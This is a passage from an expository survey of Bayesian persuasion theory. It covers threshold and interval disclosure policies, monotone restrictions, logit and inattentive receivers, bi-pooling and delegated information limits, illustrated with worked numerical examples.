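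Theorem 1 of that paper assumes a strictly S-shaped curve and finitely many states. On the reversed scale, it implies that every optimal monotone policy is bottom pooling with the same threshold state as the best unrestricted policy. The sender either always pools the threshold state or always reveals it.

The sender has to compare pooling the whole threshold state with revealing it, because rounding θ to the nearest whole number can give the wrong answer. In the five-state instance with a rational receiver, θ is 2/3, but pooling the whole fourth state reduces acceptance to zero, while revealing it gives 0.5. When low states favour acceptance, as they do here, a sender who cares only about acceptance can always reveal the threshold state and lose no more than the probability of the part she had pooled. The loss from a ban on randomising therefore shrinks to zero as the number of states grows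 and each becomes less likely.

A smaller example uses the payoff curve from the earlier sections, V(m) = ½ + 4(m − ½)³, with states 0, 0.4 and 1 equally likely. High states now favour acceptance, and the curve is again inverse S-shaped.

| Policy | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|
| Pool 0, 0.4 and 2/15 of state 1 | 0.600 |
| Pool 0 and 0.4, reveal 1 | 0.595 |
| Pool all three states | 0.500 |
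| Reveal all three states | 0.499 |
| Reveal 0, pool 0.4 and 1 | 0.355 |

The best policy randomises in state 1, sometimes pooling it and sometimes leaving it out of the pool. The best of the four monotone policies always leaves state 1 out, and randomising improves on it by only half a percentage point.

### Why linear programming no longer works

The unrestricted problem is a linear program because the sender can toss a coin between any two policies and get the average of their payoffs. The monotone rule forbids this coin toss, so with n states she must choose one of 2ⁿ⁻¹ policies. A bounding function still gives a valid upper limit on her payoff, but that limit may be higher than any monotone policy can achieve. In the three-state example, the lowest such limit is 0.600, so this method cannot prove that 0.595 is the highest payoff from a monotone policy.

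Kolotilin and colleagues instead show how to improve any monotone policy that lacks the threshold form. In the bottom-pooling version, such a policy has a pool of two or more states with another message below it. If splitting off the lowest state of that pool does not raise the sender's payoff, merging the whole pool with the message below does.

The reason is the curvature of V. If V were convex over the whole pool, splitting would help. So if splitting does not help, the pool's lowest state must lie in the concave stretch, along with everything below it. This favours merging, but the pool's mean may still lie in the convex stretch, so the proof combines four inequalities about the values of V to show that merging helps. In the table, the policy that reveals 0 and pools the other two states does worse than both alternatives.

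The rest of the proof uses the single peak, which implies that the best policy without a split state must be either the closest one below the peak or the closest one above it. For the five states, the pooled masses that split no state are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The peak for a rational receiver is at 0.7, so the best of these must be 0.5 or 0.8.

### Deterministic policies that are not monotone

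A sender who can't randomise can sometimes do better by pooling states that are not neighbours than by using any monotone policy. Kolotilin and colleagues give an example with the states 0, ε and 1, where ε is small and positive, and a payoff for which top pooling is best. They start with only 0 and 1, equally likely. The best policy then reveals state 0 with some probability q below ½ and otherwise pools it with 1. Next, they move a share q of the probability on 0 to ε. By revealing ε and pooling 0 with 1, the sender gets almost the same result without randomising. If ε is small enough, this is the best deterministic policy, even though it isn't monotone, since the revealed state lies between the two pooled ones.

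Suppose the receiver accepts at an expected state of 0.6, which makes q equal to 1/3. States 0, ε and 1 then have probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Pooling 0 with 1 gives a mean of exactly 0.6, so the receiver accepts with probability 5/6. The best monotone policy pools ε with 1 and achieves an acceptance probability of only 2/3.

The 2019 draft has an example in which the middle state is not close to either end. The states 0, ¼ and 1 have probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the receiver accepts if the expected state is at least ½. The best policy pools state 1 with half of state ¼, which gives an acceptance probability of 1/2. Pooling state 1 with all of state ¼ would lower the expected state below ½. State 0 is much rarer, so pooling all of it with state 1 gives an expected state of exactly ½ and an acceptance probability of 1/3, the most that any deterministic policy can achieve. The best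 monotone policy does no better than full disclosure, which gives 1/6.

*On Monotone Persuasion* describes how a government could carry out such policies through two media outlets. Each outlet reports whether the government's quality exceeds its own standard, so citizens who follow both can distinguish three levels of quality. A ban on the stricter outlet pools the upper two levels, and a ban on the more lenient one pools the lower two. No ban can pool the highest and lowest levels while leaving the middle one separate. To do that, the government would have to let citizens learn only whether the two outlets agree. To split the middle level, it could force the stricter outlet to repeat the other's report some of the time.

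## How does the threshold move when the sender or the receiver changes?

A bottom-pooling policy with a higher threshold is less informative than one with a lower threshold, because merging some of the lower-threshold policy's messages reproduces it. A change in the sender or the receiver therefore leads to less disclosure exactly when it raises the best threshold. For top pooling, less disclosure means a lower threshold.

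Kolotilin and colleagues state that, under top pooling, the sender reveals less if she becomes more risk averse, if her payoff curve shifts to the left, or if she puts less weight on the receiver's welfare. Under bottom pooling, more risk aversion and less weight on the receiver's welfare also make her reveal less, but a leftward shift in her payoff curve makes her reveal more.

### A more risk-averse sender

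A sender with payoff curve V₂ is more risk averse than one with V₁ if V₂ = φ(V₁) for some increasing, concave function φ. Suppose that both curves are inverse S-shaped and that the first sender would not lose by raising a threshold t. The tangent to V₁ at the pool mean μ is then on or above the curve at t:

V₁(t) ≤ V₁(μ) + V₁′(μ)(t − μ).

A concave function never rises above its own tangent, so

φ(V₁(t)) ≤ φ(V₁(μ)) + φ′(V₁(μ)) · [V₁(t) − V₁(μ)] ≤ φ(V₁(μ)) + φ′(V₁(μ)) · V₁′(μ)(t − μ).

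The last expression is the height at t of the tangent to V₂ at μ, so the second sender would not lose by raising t either. Since each sender's payoff has a single peak in t, the second sender's best threshold is at least as high as the first's. The argument doesn't depend on t being above μ, so it applies at both ends of the scale.

The assumption about V₂ matters because a sufficiently concave φ can bend the top of an inverse S-shaped curve downwards, and a bottom pool may then no longer be optimal.

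If the sender cares only about acceptance, greater risk aversion means that the ratio of the new density of outside options to the old one falls as r rises, so lenient receivers become relatively more common. In the earlier example with density 12(r − ½)² and a uniform state, changing the density to 8(r − ½)²(2 − r) raises the best threshold from 0.75 to about 0.76.

### A curve that shifts sideways

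Kolotilin and colleagues' second result covers changes that move each point of the payoff curve to the left by a constant amount, proportionally, or both. The curve must be S-shaped on the whole number line, because the shift brings new parts of it into the range of possible states.

For top pooling, the reason is clearest in the earlier case where almost all outside options are close to one value and the sender keeps the pool mean just above it. If that value falls, she can add lower states to the pool and still win acceptance.

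With bottom pooling, the sender reveals less if the payoff curve shifts to the right. With a cubic payoff and a uniform state, the best threshold is 1.5 times the inflection point, so moving the inflection point from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.9.

Receivers become more lenient here, so the example does not show that stricter receivers lead to less disclosure. The density of outside options is now proportional to (r − 0.6)². The shift removes some of the strictest receivers from the top of the scale and adds lenient ones at the bottom, so the average outside option falls from 0.5 to 0.32.

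### A sender who cares less about the receiver

Kolotilin and colleagues assume that the density of outside options is log-concave, which guarantees top pooling. Under this assumption, they show that lowering ρ, the weight on the receiver's welfare, makes V more risk averse. The inequality they use may not hold for a log-convex density, the case that leads to bottom pooling.

The formula that expresses the slope of the sender's payoff through curvature gives a shorter argument for both cases. For bottom pooling, with V″ = g′ + ρg, it becomes

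W′(t) = −f(t) ∫ [g′(z) + ρg(z)](t − z) dz, with the integral running from μ to t.

Since g is positive, lowering ρ raises W′ at every threshold, so the best threshold cannot fall. In the earlier example with density proportional to 1/(1 + r), lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.75 raises the best threshold from about 0.17 to about 0.51. When ρ is 0.6 or less, the sender reveals nothing.

In the second part of the third result, Kolotilin and colleagues also prove that, for log-concave densities and a given weight ρ, the sender reveals less if the distribution of outside options shifts left.

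### Comparisons without a threshold

These results compare one threshold with another, so they apply only when a threshold policy is optimal both before and after the change. Curello and Sinander drop this requirement, but some pairs of policies then cannot be ranked by informativeness. For example, a policy that pools the states below 0.4 and one that pools the states above 0.6 each reveal states that the other hides.

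Their first theorem shows that a change in the payoff curve never leads the sender to a strictly less informative policy exactly when it makes the curve more convex, in a coarse sense that they define. Their second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the payoff curve for every such change to lead to a policy at least as informative as before, whatever the prior.

### A better-informed receiver

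A receiver who learns something on his own also changes the sender's payoff curve. In Kolotilin's example, a school wants an employer to hire a student, who is a "peach" with probability 0.2 and otherwise a "lemon". The employer gains 1 from hiring a peach, loses 1 from hiring a lemon, and hires if a peach is at least as likely as a lemon.

The school commits to a grading policy. After seeing the grade, the employer holds an interview, which gives the right answer with probability p between ½ and 1. The school needs at most three grades. An A persuades the employer whatever the interview shows, a B persuades him only after a positive interview, and a C never persuades him.

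The school makes each grade just good enough to leave the employer indifferent about hiring an A student after a negative interview and a B student after a positive one. This requires a share p of A students and a share 1 − p of B students to be peaches. A B student has a positive interview with probability 2p(1 − p).

Peaches are scarce, so the school compares how many hires each grade produces per peach. An A produces 1/p and a B produces 2p, which are equal at p = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Below that point, the school uses A and C. Between that point and 4/5, it uses B and C. Above 4/5, giving everyone a B would not use up all the peaches, so the school uses A and B.

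| Interview precision | Grades | Probability of hiring | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | A, C | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.60 | A, C | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | A, C | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | B, C | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.80 | B, C | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.90 | A, B | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | A, B | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Just below 1/√2, the school designs the A grade to convince an employer who has had a bad interview, so an employer who has had a good one profits from hiring. Just above 1/√2, the school stops trying to convince employers after bad interviews and lets so many lemons into the B grade that an employer is indifferent about hiring even after a good interview. The employer's expected gain drops from about 0.12 to zero.

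From there to 4/5, the probability of hiring is 0.4p, so better interviews help the school. A positive result from a more reliable interview is stronger evidence, so the school can give more lemons a B. Kolotilin suggests that unreliable job interviews may benefit employers because they lead schools to give more informative grades.

Better information can hurt the receiver and help the sender only when it is private and of intermediate quality. Kolotilin shows, under mild assumptions, that the receiver does best when he knows the state and worst when he has no information of his own, and that the opposite holds for the sender. Better public information, which the sender also sees, never hurts the receiver or helps the sender. But with two states, if an uninformed receiver would refuse, there is always some improvement in his private information that hurts him and helps the sender. That improvement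 may have to make only one of the two signals more accurate. Kolotilin cites an example by Bergemann and Morris in which the sender always loses when both signals become more accurate together.

### A receiver who makes mistakes

Feng and colleagues model an imperfectly rational receiver with the logit rule, also called quantal response, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. He updates his beliefs correctly but chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the action's expected utility. If refusing is better than accepting by x on average, he accepts with probability

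1/(1 + e^(βx)).

One interpretation is that the receiver adds random noise to the value of each action, with less noise at a higher β, and picks the action with the higher total. As before, low states favour acceptance.

When a rational receiver would otherwise refuse, the sender's best pool has a mean of zero, which makes the receiver just willing to accept. A logit receiver accepts the same pool with probability only ½, however rarely he errs, because the formula equals ½ at x = 0 for every finite β.

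The sender can avoid this by leaving some of the least persuasive states out of the pool. The receiver then accepts the common message more often, although the sender uses it less often. In the five-state example from the previous section, the best policy for a rational receiver pools a mass of 0.7. The following table compares that policy with the best one for each β.

| Precision β | Best pooled mass | Acceptance under best policy | Acceptance with pooled mass 0.7 |
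|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| perfectly rational | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A sender who assumes the receiver is perfectly rational loses the most when the receiver is almost perfectly rational. At β = 100, a slightly smaller pool would nearly double the sender's payoff.

Feng and colleagues prove that the best pooled mass never rises as β falls, so a less rational receiver gets at least as much information. A lower β stretches the response curve horizontally around zero. For a given threshold, the tangent then touches the curve further to the left, so the pool mean has to be lower and the pool smaller. Kolotilin and colleagues' first two results don't cover this change, because the stretch moves points on either side of zero in opposite directions and is not a concave transformation.

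The contact point can move only a limited distance. As β approaches zero, the relevant part of the logit curve becomes nearly cubic, so the contact point for a threshold t approaches −t/2, as in the earlier worked example. Because of this limit, the third state in the five-state example stays in the pool for every positive β.

The extra information also helps the receiver, who does at least as well under the policy designed for his own β as under the one designed for a rational receiver. More information doesn't always help a logit receiver. Feng and colleagues have an example in which it leaves him strictly worse off, which can't happen to a rational receiver.

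### When the sender does not know how rational the receiver is

If β is unknown, the sender can choose a policy by how it performs at the worst possible β. Feng and colleagues consider three ways to measure this:

- the share she gets of the payoff she could have had if she had known β, which she wants to be as large as possible
- her payoff itself, which she also wants to be as large as possible
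- her regret, the difference between the payoff she could have had and the one she gets, which she wants to be as small as possible

Under each criterion, some single-threshold policy is optimal among all policies. The sender can always choose such a policy that pools no more than the sender's best policy when the receiver is rational. The three criteria can lead to different thresholds, and the second may not determine a unique one. In one three-state example, every pooled mass from one half to 1 guarantees the same payoff.

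The proof for the first criterion treats the problem as a game in which an adversary picks β, possibly at random.

1. For a given policy and a given distribution over β, the sender's score is her average share of the attainable payoff. It is linear in the distribution and in the policy, if she may use any policy at all, so a minimax theorem applies and it does not matter who moves first.
2. If the adversary moves first, the sender faces a weighted average of logit curves. Each is concave below zero and convex above, so their average is too. By Kolotilin and colleagues' theorem, bottom pooling is a best response.
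3. This does not yet give one threshold that works against every β, because the best response changes with the distribution.
4. Feng and colleagues close this gap by showing that the sender's score has a single peak in the pooled mass q for every distribution over β. Sion's minimax theorem requires only this kind of single peak, together with linearity on the adversary's side and continuity, so the order of moves can be reversed again with the sender restricted to choosing q.

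The argument first puts an upper limit on β and then lets that limit grow, with a separate check for perfect rationality.

For the first criterion, the best threshold policy guarantees at least 89.96 percent of the attainable payoff, whatever the states, their probabilities and β. The policy designed for a rational receiver guarantees only 50 percent. Its pool has a mean of at most zero, so a logit receiver accepts at least half the time in the pooled states. The best policy for his actual β could at most make him accept every time in those states, and both policies reveal the remaining ones.

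One example with two states attains both bounds. The state is −1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, so the prior mean is zero. A rational receiver accepts with no information, so the policy designed for him reveals nothing. Under that policy, a logit receiver accepts half the time. As β grows, the sender can bring his probability of acceptance close to 1 by leaving a shrinking part of the high state out of the pool, so revealing nothing gives her only about half of what she could get.

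The robust policy pools a mass of about 0.90, with a mean of about −0.22. A rational receiver accepts this pool and refuses the rest, so the sender loses about a tenth of her payoff. She also keeps close to 90 percent of her payoff when β is about 3.3. She would lose more with a rational receiver if the pool were smaller, and more at that intermediate β if it were larger.

The same guarantee holds on average for a population whose members differ in β, so tailoring the policy to each person could add at most 10.04 percent of the attainable payoff. This limits how much a platform should spend on estimating how rational each user is.

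The rational policy's guarantee depends on revealing the states outside the pool one by one. A perfectly rational receiver refuses all of these states anyway, so a pass/fail report works equally well with him. An earlier version of *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) shows that a pass/fail report can do arbitrarily badly with a logit receiver. This receiver sometimes accepts a state just outside the pool by mistake, but hardly ever does if the sender pools it with much worse ones. The same version proves that if β is unknown and the sender's gain from acceptance varies with the state, no policy guarantees a fixed share of the attainable payoff, even with two states.

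### A receiver who may not pay attention

A pool that barely persuades also fails if reading the message takes effort. The receiver from the first section, who accepts at an expected quality of 0.7, gains nothing on average when the sender pools everything above 0.4. He therefore won't make even a small effort to read the message, and he refuses without reading it.

When attention is costly to the receiver, the sender has to make the message worth reading. If she pools the states above t, his expected gain from reading is (1 − t)(t − 0.4)/2, which must be at least the cost of attention. At a cost of 0.01, she raises the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.435, and the probability of acceptance falls from 0.60 to 0.56. At a cost of 0.03, the threshold is about 0.53. If the cost exceeds 0.045, the value of full disclosure to him, he won't read the message under any policy.

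*Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) studies this problem when the receiver's outside option and cost of attention are both private. The receiver knows the policy and chooses an effort e, which is the probability that he sees the message. If he doesn't see it, he keeps his prior belief. Receivers whose outside options are close to the prior mean have the most to gain from seeing the message, because they are the least sure what to do. Those with very high or very low outside options may make no effort.

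Effort depends on the whole policy, so the sender's payoff from one message depends on what the receiver would have learned from the other messages. The standard proof with a bounding function therefore does not work. Dall'Ara instead shows how to replace any policy with a top-pooling policy that is at least as good for the sender, provided the density of outside options is single-peaked with the same peak at every level of attention cost. As with costless attention, the sender gains nothing by offering a menu of policies for different receivers. Dall'Ara's results concern only top pooling.

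A small attention cost leads to more disclosure if the sender knows the cost, the cost is proportional to effort, and the best policy without the cost has a threshold strictly inside the scale. *The Extensive Margin of Bayesian Persuasion* (Dall'Ara, 2023), an earlier version, proves a similar result that is not limited to small costs. If the sender knows the outside option but not the cost, she reveals more when higher costs become more likely. Dall'Ara reports that Bloedel and Segal also find top pooling optimal in a model where the receiver chooses which parts of the message to study and his attention cost is proportional to how much his uncertainty falls.

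Top pooling may no longer be optimal if the sender values attention for its own sake, as a government does when it earns advertising revenue from the media it controls. Dall'Ara shows that when the cost is known and proportional to effort, and the density of outside options peaks at or above the prior mean, the sender has an optimal policy that splits the pool in two. She reveals the low states, sends one message for the intermediate states and sends another for the highest ones. The extra message gives more receivers a reason to pay attention.

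## When is one threshold no longer enough?

A single threshold suits a payoff curve V whose curvature changes sign once. But V can also be concave at the bottom, convex in the middle and concave again at the top, for example when many receivers are easy to please and most of the others have similar, higher standards. This shape favours interval disclosure, which pools states at both ends of the scale and reveals those in the middle. However, the two pools can interfere with each other, and the best policy may then reveal no state exactly, or even pool states that are not adjacent.

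A family of curves shows all the cases. Let the state be uniform on [0, 1] and let

V(m) = 1 − [(m − ½)² − k²]².

This curve has two peaks of equal height, at ½ − k and ½ + k. The best policy depends on how far apart the peaks are.

| Peaks of V | Best policy | Best policy that pools only neighbours and never randomises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.90 | reveal states from 0.41 to 0.59, pool each end | the same |
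| 0.22 and 0.78 | pass/fail with its cutoff at 0.5 | the same |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | two overlapping pools with means 0.30 and 0.70 | pass/fail with its cutoff at 0.5 |
| 0.35 and 0.65 | two overlapping pools with means 0.35 and 0.65 | reveal nothing |

### From interval disclosure to pass/fail

As long as a revealed range separates the two pools, the sender can choose each threshold independently, and each satisfies the usual tangency condition for a single threshold. In the first row of the table, the pools have means of about 0.21 and 0.79.

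As the peaks move closer together, the revealed range shrinks. It disappears when they are about 0.61 apart. From then on, any state that leaves one pool has to join the other, so the sender compares its value in the two pools. At the best cutoff, the tangents to V at the two pool means cross:

V(m₁) + V′(m₁)(t − m₁) = V(m₂) + V′(m₂)(t − m₂),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means below and above the cutoff t.

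The two tangents, joined at t, are the natural bounding function. They form a convex function only if the upper tangent's slope is at least as large as the lower one's, V′(m₁) ≤ V′(m₂). In the example, the pool means are ¼ and ¾, and the condition holds as long as the peaks are at least ½ apart. If they are closer, V slopes upwards at ¼ and downwards at ¾, so the sender would like both means closer to the centre. Moving the cutoff cannot do that, because with a uniform state the averages below and above any cutoff are exactly ½ apart.

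### Overlapping pools

A sender can bring the two means closer by putting some very low states into the high pool. Take a simpler curve with peaks at 0.3 and 0.7,

V(m) = 1 − min(|m − 0.3|, |m − 0.7|),

and a uniform state. She sends one message for states between 0.05 and 0.55, which average 0.3, and another for all the rest, which average 0.7. Each message has probability ½, and her payoff is 1, the highest value V takes.

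| Policy | Posterior means | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 0.05 to 0.55, pool the rest | 0.3 and 0.7 | 1.00 |
| Pass/fail, cutoff at 0.6 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Pass/fail, cutoff at 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Reveal everything | every state | 0.87 |
| Reveal nothing | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The cutoff at 0.6 gives the first pool the ideal mean but the second a mean of 0.8. No other policy that pools only neighbouring states and never randomises does better than 0.96.

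Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal persuasion via bi-pooling*, call a policy "bi-pooling" if it divides part of the scale into intervals, uses at most two posterior means within each, and reveals every state outside them. They also show exactly which pairs of means an interval allows. For a uniform state, one mean must lie on each side of the interval's midpoint, and the two can be at most half the interval's length apart. For other priors, when the cutoff is set so that the states below it average the lower mean, the states above it must average at least the higher mean.

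When V has two peaks, the candidates for the two means are the points where V touches its double tangent, a straight line that lies on or above V and meets it at two points. Bi-pooling is optimal if the prior mean lies between those points and the prior is spread out enough to make the pair feasible. The double tangent then serves as the bounding function. The sender's payoff equals the line's height at the prior mean, so the concave-envelope bound from the section on proofs, which is usually too high, is exact here.

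The same two means can come from several policies. Each has a drawback if outsiders must check the policy or accept it as fair:

- The sender can pool the states from 0.05 to 0.55. This involves no randomness, but states below 0.05 get the better message and states just above it get the worse one.
- She can send the high message for every state above 0.6, and for each state below 0.6 with probability one sixth. Higher states then never have a worse chance of the high message, but she has to randomise.

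Arieli and colleagues prove that every problem in which payoffs depend on the posterior mean has an optimal policy of the second type, in which a higher state never has worse prospects.

### If the sender may pool only neighbours

Regulators and schools may be unable to use either policy. *On Monotone Persuasion*, by Kolotilin and colleagues, finds the best deterministic rule that pools only neighbouring states. Its Theorem 2 assumes a continuous state and a smooth payoff curve that is strictly concave, then strictly convex, then strictly concave. Under these assumptions, the best such rule always belongs to the interval disclosure family, and three checks made in order determine its form.

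1. If two thresholds in the convex stretch each satisfy their own tangency condition, and the lower-pool threshold is below the upper-pool one, the sender reveals the states between them and pools each end.
2. If there are no such thresholds but some pass/fail rule beats silence, the best rule is pass/fail.
3. Otherwise she reveals nothing.

The proof first rules out most alternatives. Any range of states that the sender reveals must lie in the convex stretch, because she would gain by pooling any part that fell in a concave stretch. Each concave stretch can contain the mean of at most one pool, because merging two such pools would raise her payoff.

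Whenever the best unrestricted policy needs overlapping pools, a sender who cannot use them does strictly worse. For the smooth curve with peaks at 0.3 and 0.7, a pass/fail rule gains about 68 percent as much over no disclosure as overlapping pools do. With peaks at 0.35 and 0.65, the restricted sender cannot improve on no disclosure.

Kolotilin and colleagues apply the theorem to a government that decides which media outlets may operate in a polarised society. When the prior is spread out enough for overlapping pools, the government permits one moderate outlet or none. It bans even the outlets that support it most, because if a very friendly outlet were permitted and declined to endorse the government, the government's supporters would learn that things were bad.

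### Why two messages per interval are enough

A curve with more humps does not need more messages in each interval. This follows from the geometry of the feasible distributions of posterior means, which form a convex set. The sender's payoff is linear in the distribution, so some optimum is an extreme point of the set, a distribution that is not an average of two other feasible ones.

Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, and Arieli and colleagues independently showed that these extreme points are exactly the bi-pooling distributions. To see why a third mean is unnecessary, suppose that a policy produces the means 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 within one interval, and that the limit on spread does not bind anywhere inside it. The sender could shift a little probability from 0.5 to the two outer means, half to each, or shift the same amount in the opposite direction.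 Both changes preserve the overall mean and are feasible if they are small. The original distribution is the average of the two new ones, so at least one of them is no worse for her. With only two means, no such shift is possible, because the average state in the interval fixes their probabilities.

A class of policies smaller than bi-pooling would not be enough. Arieli and colleagues show that every bi-pooling distribution is the only optimum for some continuous payoff curve.

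The result also explains why a curve that is convex and then concave never needs overlapping pools. A line above such a curve can touch the concave part only once. It can touch the convex part only at the bottom of the scale, where a pool of states drawn from a continuous prior cannot have its mean.

For a complicated curve, the bounding function is a chain of pieces. Each piece either follows V or is a straight line that touches V at the mean of one pool or at a feasible pair of means. Arieli and colleagues recommend starting with the double tangents, the lines that touch V at two points, because a curve usually has few of them. In their example, the state is uniform and the curve has seven alternating convex and concave stretches but only three double tangents. Two of these are ruled out because their means are more than half an interval apart. The third leads to a policy with overlapping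 pools at the bottom, one ordinary pool above them and full disclosure at the top.

This still requires a search, followed by a proof. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2026), in a survey also called *Extreme Points and Majorization*, explain why no direct construction is known. The bounding function must be convex, and there is generally no lowest convex function above a curve. A lowest concave function always exists, which makes the reverse problem, where the chooser spreads a distribution out instead of contracting it, much easier to solve.

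The interval structure also applies only when the state is a single number. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) extends the description of extreme points to states with several coordinates. It includes a two-coordinate example in which revealing only the sum of the coordinates gives the unique best distribution of posterior means. States with the same sum form a pool, and each pool has a single mean.

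### A receiver with evidence of his own

So far, two messages with the same mean have had the same effect. That changes if the receiver has private evidence about the state. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, give the example of an online platform that wants a customer to buy a product. Its quality s is uniform between 0 and 1, and buying gives the customer a payoff of s − ¾. The customer forms an impression of the product before he hears from the platform, and this impression is good with probability s and bad otherwise.

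A message that reveals a quality of exactly 0.75 and one that leaves 0.5 and 1 equally likely both imply a mean quality of 0.75. After the first, the customer is indifferent about buying, whatever his impression. After the second, a customer with a good impression expects a quality of 0.83 and buys. A customer with a bad impression expects 0.5 and doesn't buy, because a product of quality 1 never makes a bad impression.

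Without private evidence, the platform would report whether quality exceeds ½. With it, the best policy uses nested intervals. Solving the example numerically gives these regions:

| Quality | Message | Who buys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 to 0.88 | "solid" | everyone |
| 0.45 to 0.66, or above 0.88 | "mixed" | customers with a good impression |
| below 0.45 | "poor" | nobody |

The customer buys with probability 0.45. A single cutoff that persuades everyone has to be at 0.625 and leads to a sale with probability 0.375. A cutoff at about 0.42 persuades only customers with a good impression and leads to a sale with probability 0.41.

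The best products go in the mixed pool because a sceptical customer thinks such high quality unlikely, so leaving them out of the "solid" message weakens that message only a little. In the mixed pool, they help to persuade a customer with a good impression. That customer thinks the poorest products in the pool unlikely, so those products do limited damage. Guo and Shmaya prove that this structure is optimal for any number of customer types, if higher quality makes more optimistic types relatively more likely. The qualities that any one type accepts form an interval, which lies inside the interval of every more optimistic type. The platform would gain nothing by asking customers for their impressions and tailoring its messages to the answers.

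Both conclusions depend on the choice being yes or no. *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents* (Candogan and Strack, 2023) allows more actions, with types that are independent of the state. The receiver's actions then need not follow the order of his types. In some states, the low and high types both take a higher action than the type between them. With n types, a sender who gives every type the same information, instead of tailoring it, may get as little as 1/n of the best payoff.

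Candogan and Strack's optimal policy still has some structure. For each report by the receiver, it divides the states into groups, and the smallest intervals containing any two groups are either nested or separate. The overlapping pools above fit this description because the interval from 0.05 to 0.55 lies inside the interval around the other pool. Extra constraints can also require more messages. With n linear constraints added to the basic problem, an interval may need up to n + 2 posterior means instead of two.

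### A sender who cares about the state itself

The posterior mean is also not enough when the sender's gain from an action depends on the true state. For example, a school may care how far an employer overrates each student. *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences* shows that the best policy then often pools states in pairs.

Suppose the receiver's action equals his posterior mean, and let v(a, ω) be the sender's marginal gain from raising the action at a in state ω. Suppose also that one message contains a low and a high state and leads to action a₁, while another contains a state between them and leads to a higher action a₂. The sender can swap a small amount of the low and high states, in proportions that average to the middle state, for an equal amount of the middle state from the second message. Neither message's mean changes, so each still leads to the same action. The low and high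 states now get the higher action more often, and the middle state less often. If v is convex in ω, the sender gains.

When v is convex, then, more extreme pairs of states should lead to higher actions, a pattern called single-dipped disclosure. When v is concave, the sender gains from the opposite exchange, so more moderate pairs should lead to higher actions. This is called single-peaked disclosure, and Guo and Shmaya's nested intervals are an example. In a single-dipped stress test, the regulator pools the weakest banks with the strongest, the next weakest with the next strongest, and so on, and the most extreme pairs receive the most funding.

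If the sender's payoff does not depend on the state, the exchange leaves it unchanged, which is why earlier sections could divide one pool into pairs without affecting anything. Threshold policies depend on that indifference. Under a condition that rules it out, every optimal message pools at most two states, so with a continuous prior no policy that pools a whole interval can be optimal. If the sender also prefers pooling any two states, in some proportion, to separating them, she pairs the lowest state with the highest and continues inward, revealing only a single state in the middle.

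### A limit on what the sender may reveal

A second pool can also appear when someone restricts a sender whose own best policy has only one. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies a designer, possibly the receiver himself, who wants the receiver to be well informed. He can set an upper limit on how informative the sender's policy is, but he cannot stop her from providing less information than he allows. Her payoff curve is convex and then concave, so without a limit she reveals the states below some threshold x* and pools the rest, whose mean is y*.

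The designer limits the sender's information to get more information from her. He can only change what she has available to blur, because if he demanded better information about high states, she would blur it again.

Suppose he forces the states in a small interval around x* into one message, with mean x slightly below x*. The sender can no longer add the states just above x* to her top pool without also adding the slightly worse ones. She keeps this message separate from her top pool if the tangent to V at the top pool's mean, y, meets the curve at x. A lower x requires a flatter tangent, which touches the concave part of V further to the right, so y must rise and the top pool must shrink. The outcome, which Bilotta and colleagues call double censorship, reveals the lowest states and puts the higher ones in two adjacent pools.

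The limit does some harm, because the receiver can no longer distinguish the states in the small new pool. If the pool has width δ, its probability is proportional to δ, and the loss from confusing the states in it is at most proportional to δ, so the expected loss is at most of order δ². The limit also raises the mean of the top pool by an amount proportional to δ. Because that pool already has a substantial probability, the designer's payoff also rises in proportion to δ. For small δ, this gain exceeds the loss, so leaving the sender unrestricted is never best for the designer in this setting.

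Bilotta and colleagues work out a case with a uniform state and V(m) = 3m² − 2m³. The receiver's expected gain in this case shows how unequal the two effects are.

| Limit | States revealed | Pools | Acceptance | Receiver's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | below 0.25 | above 0.25 | 0.526 | 0.1268 |
| small | below 0.22 | 0.22 to 0.26, above 0.26 | 0.526 | 0.1278 |
| best | none | below 1/3, above 1/3 | 0.519 | 0.1331 |

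Under the small limit, the smaller top pool raises the receiver's payoff by about 0.001, while the new pool lowers it by about 0.000003. The best limit extends the lower pool to the bottom of the scale. The receiver refuses in advance to learn how states within the lowest third differ, and the sender responds with a pass/fail report.

The method works only if there is a top pool whose mean the designer can move. If the sender knows the receiver's outside option, she never produces a mean above it, so a limit achieves nothing. The method also fails in the two-peaked case where her best policy already puts both posterior means at the peaks. Any limit that changes her behaviour can then only move the means inwards, which makes her report less informative.

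An upper limit works like a new prior, since the sender may choose any contraction of the distribution it allows, but a lower limit can't be interpreted this way. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* handles both limits together by representing each policy as the integral of its distribution function, as in the first section. The integral must stay between two curves, one for each limit. The extreme points follow one of these curves except on certain intervals, where they are straight lines, so the policy produces no posterior mean inside those intervals. A minimum, if someone can enforce it, is a more direct remedy than Bilotta and colleagues' cap because of its effect, described earlier, on a sender who pools the top.

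### Elections

Large elections can lead to interval disclosure under ordinary assumptions. Sun and colleagues study a referendum on a reform of unknown quality ω. Each voter privately knows the lowest quality at which he would support it. An information designer gains ω − φ if the reform passes, so she wants it to pass when ω exceeds her standard, φ. The result depends on the pivotal voter, whose vote decides the outcome under the voting rule.

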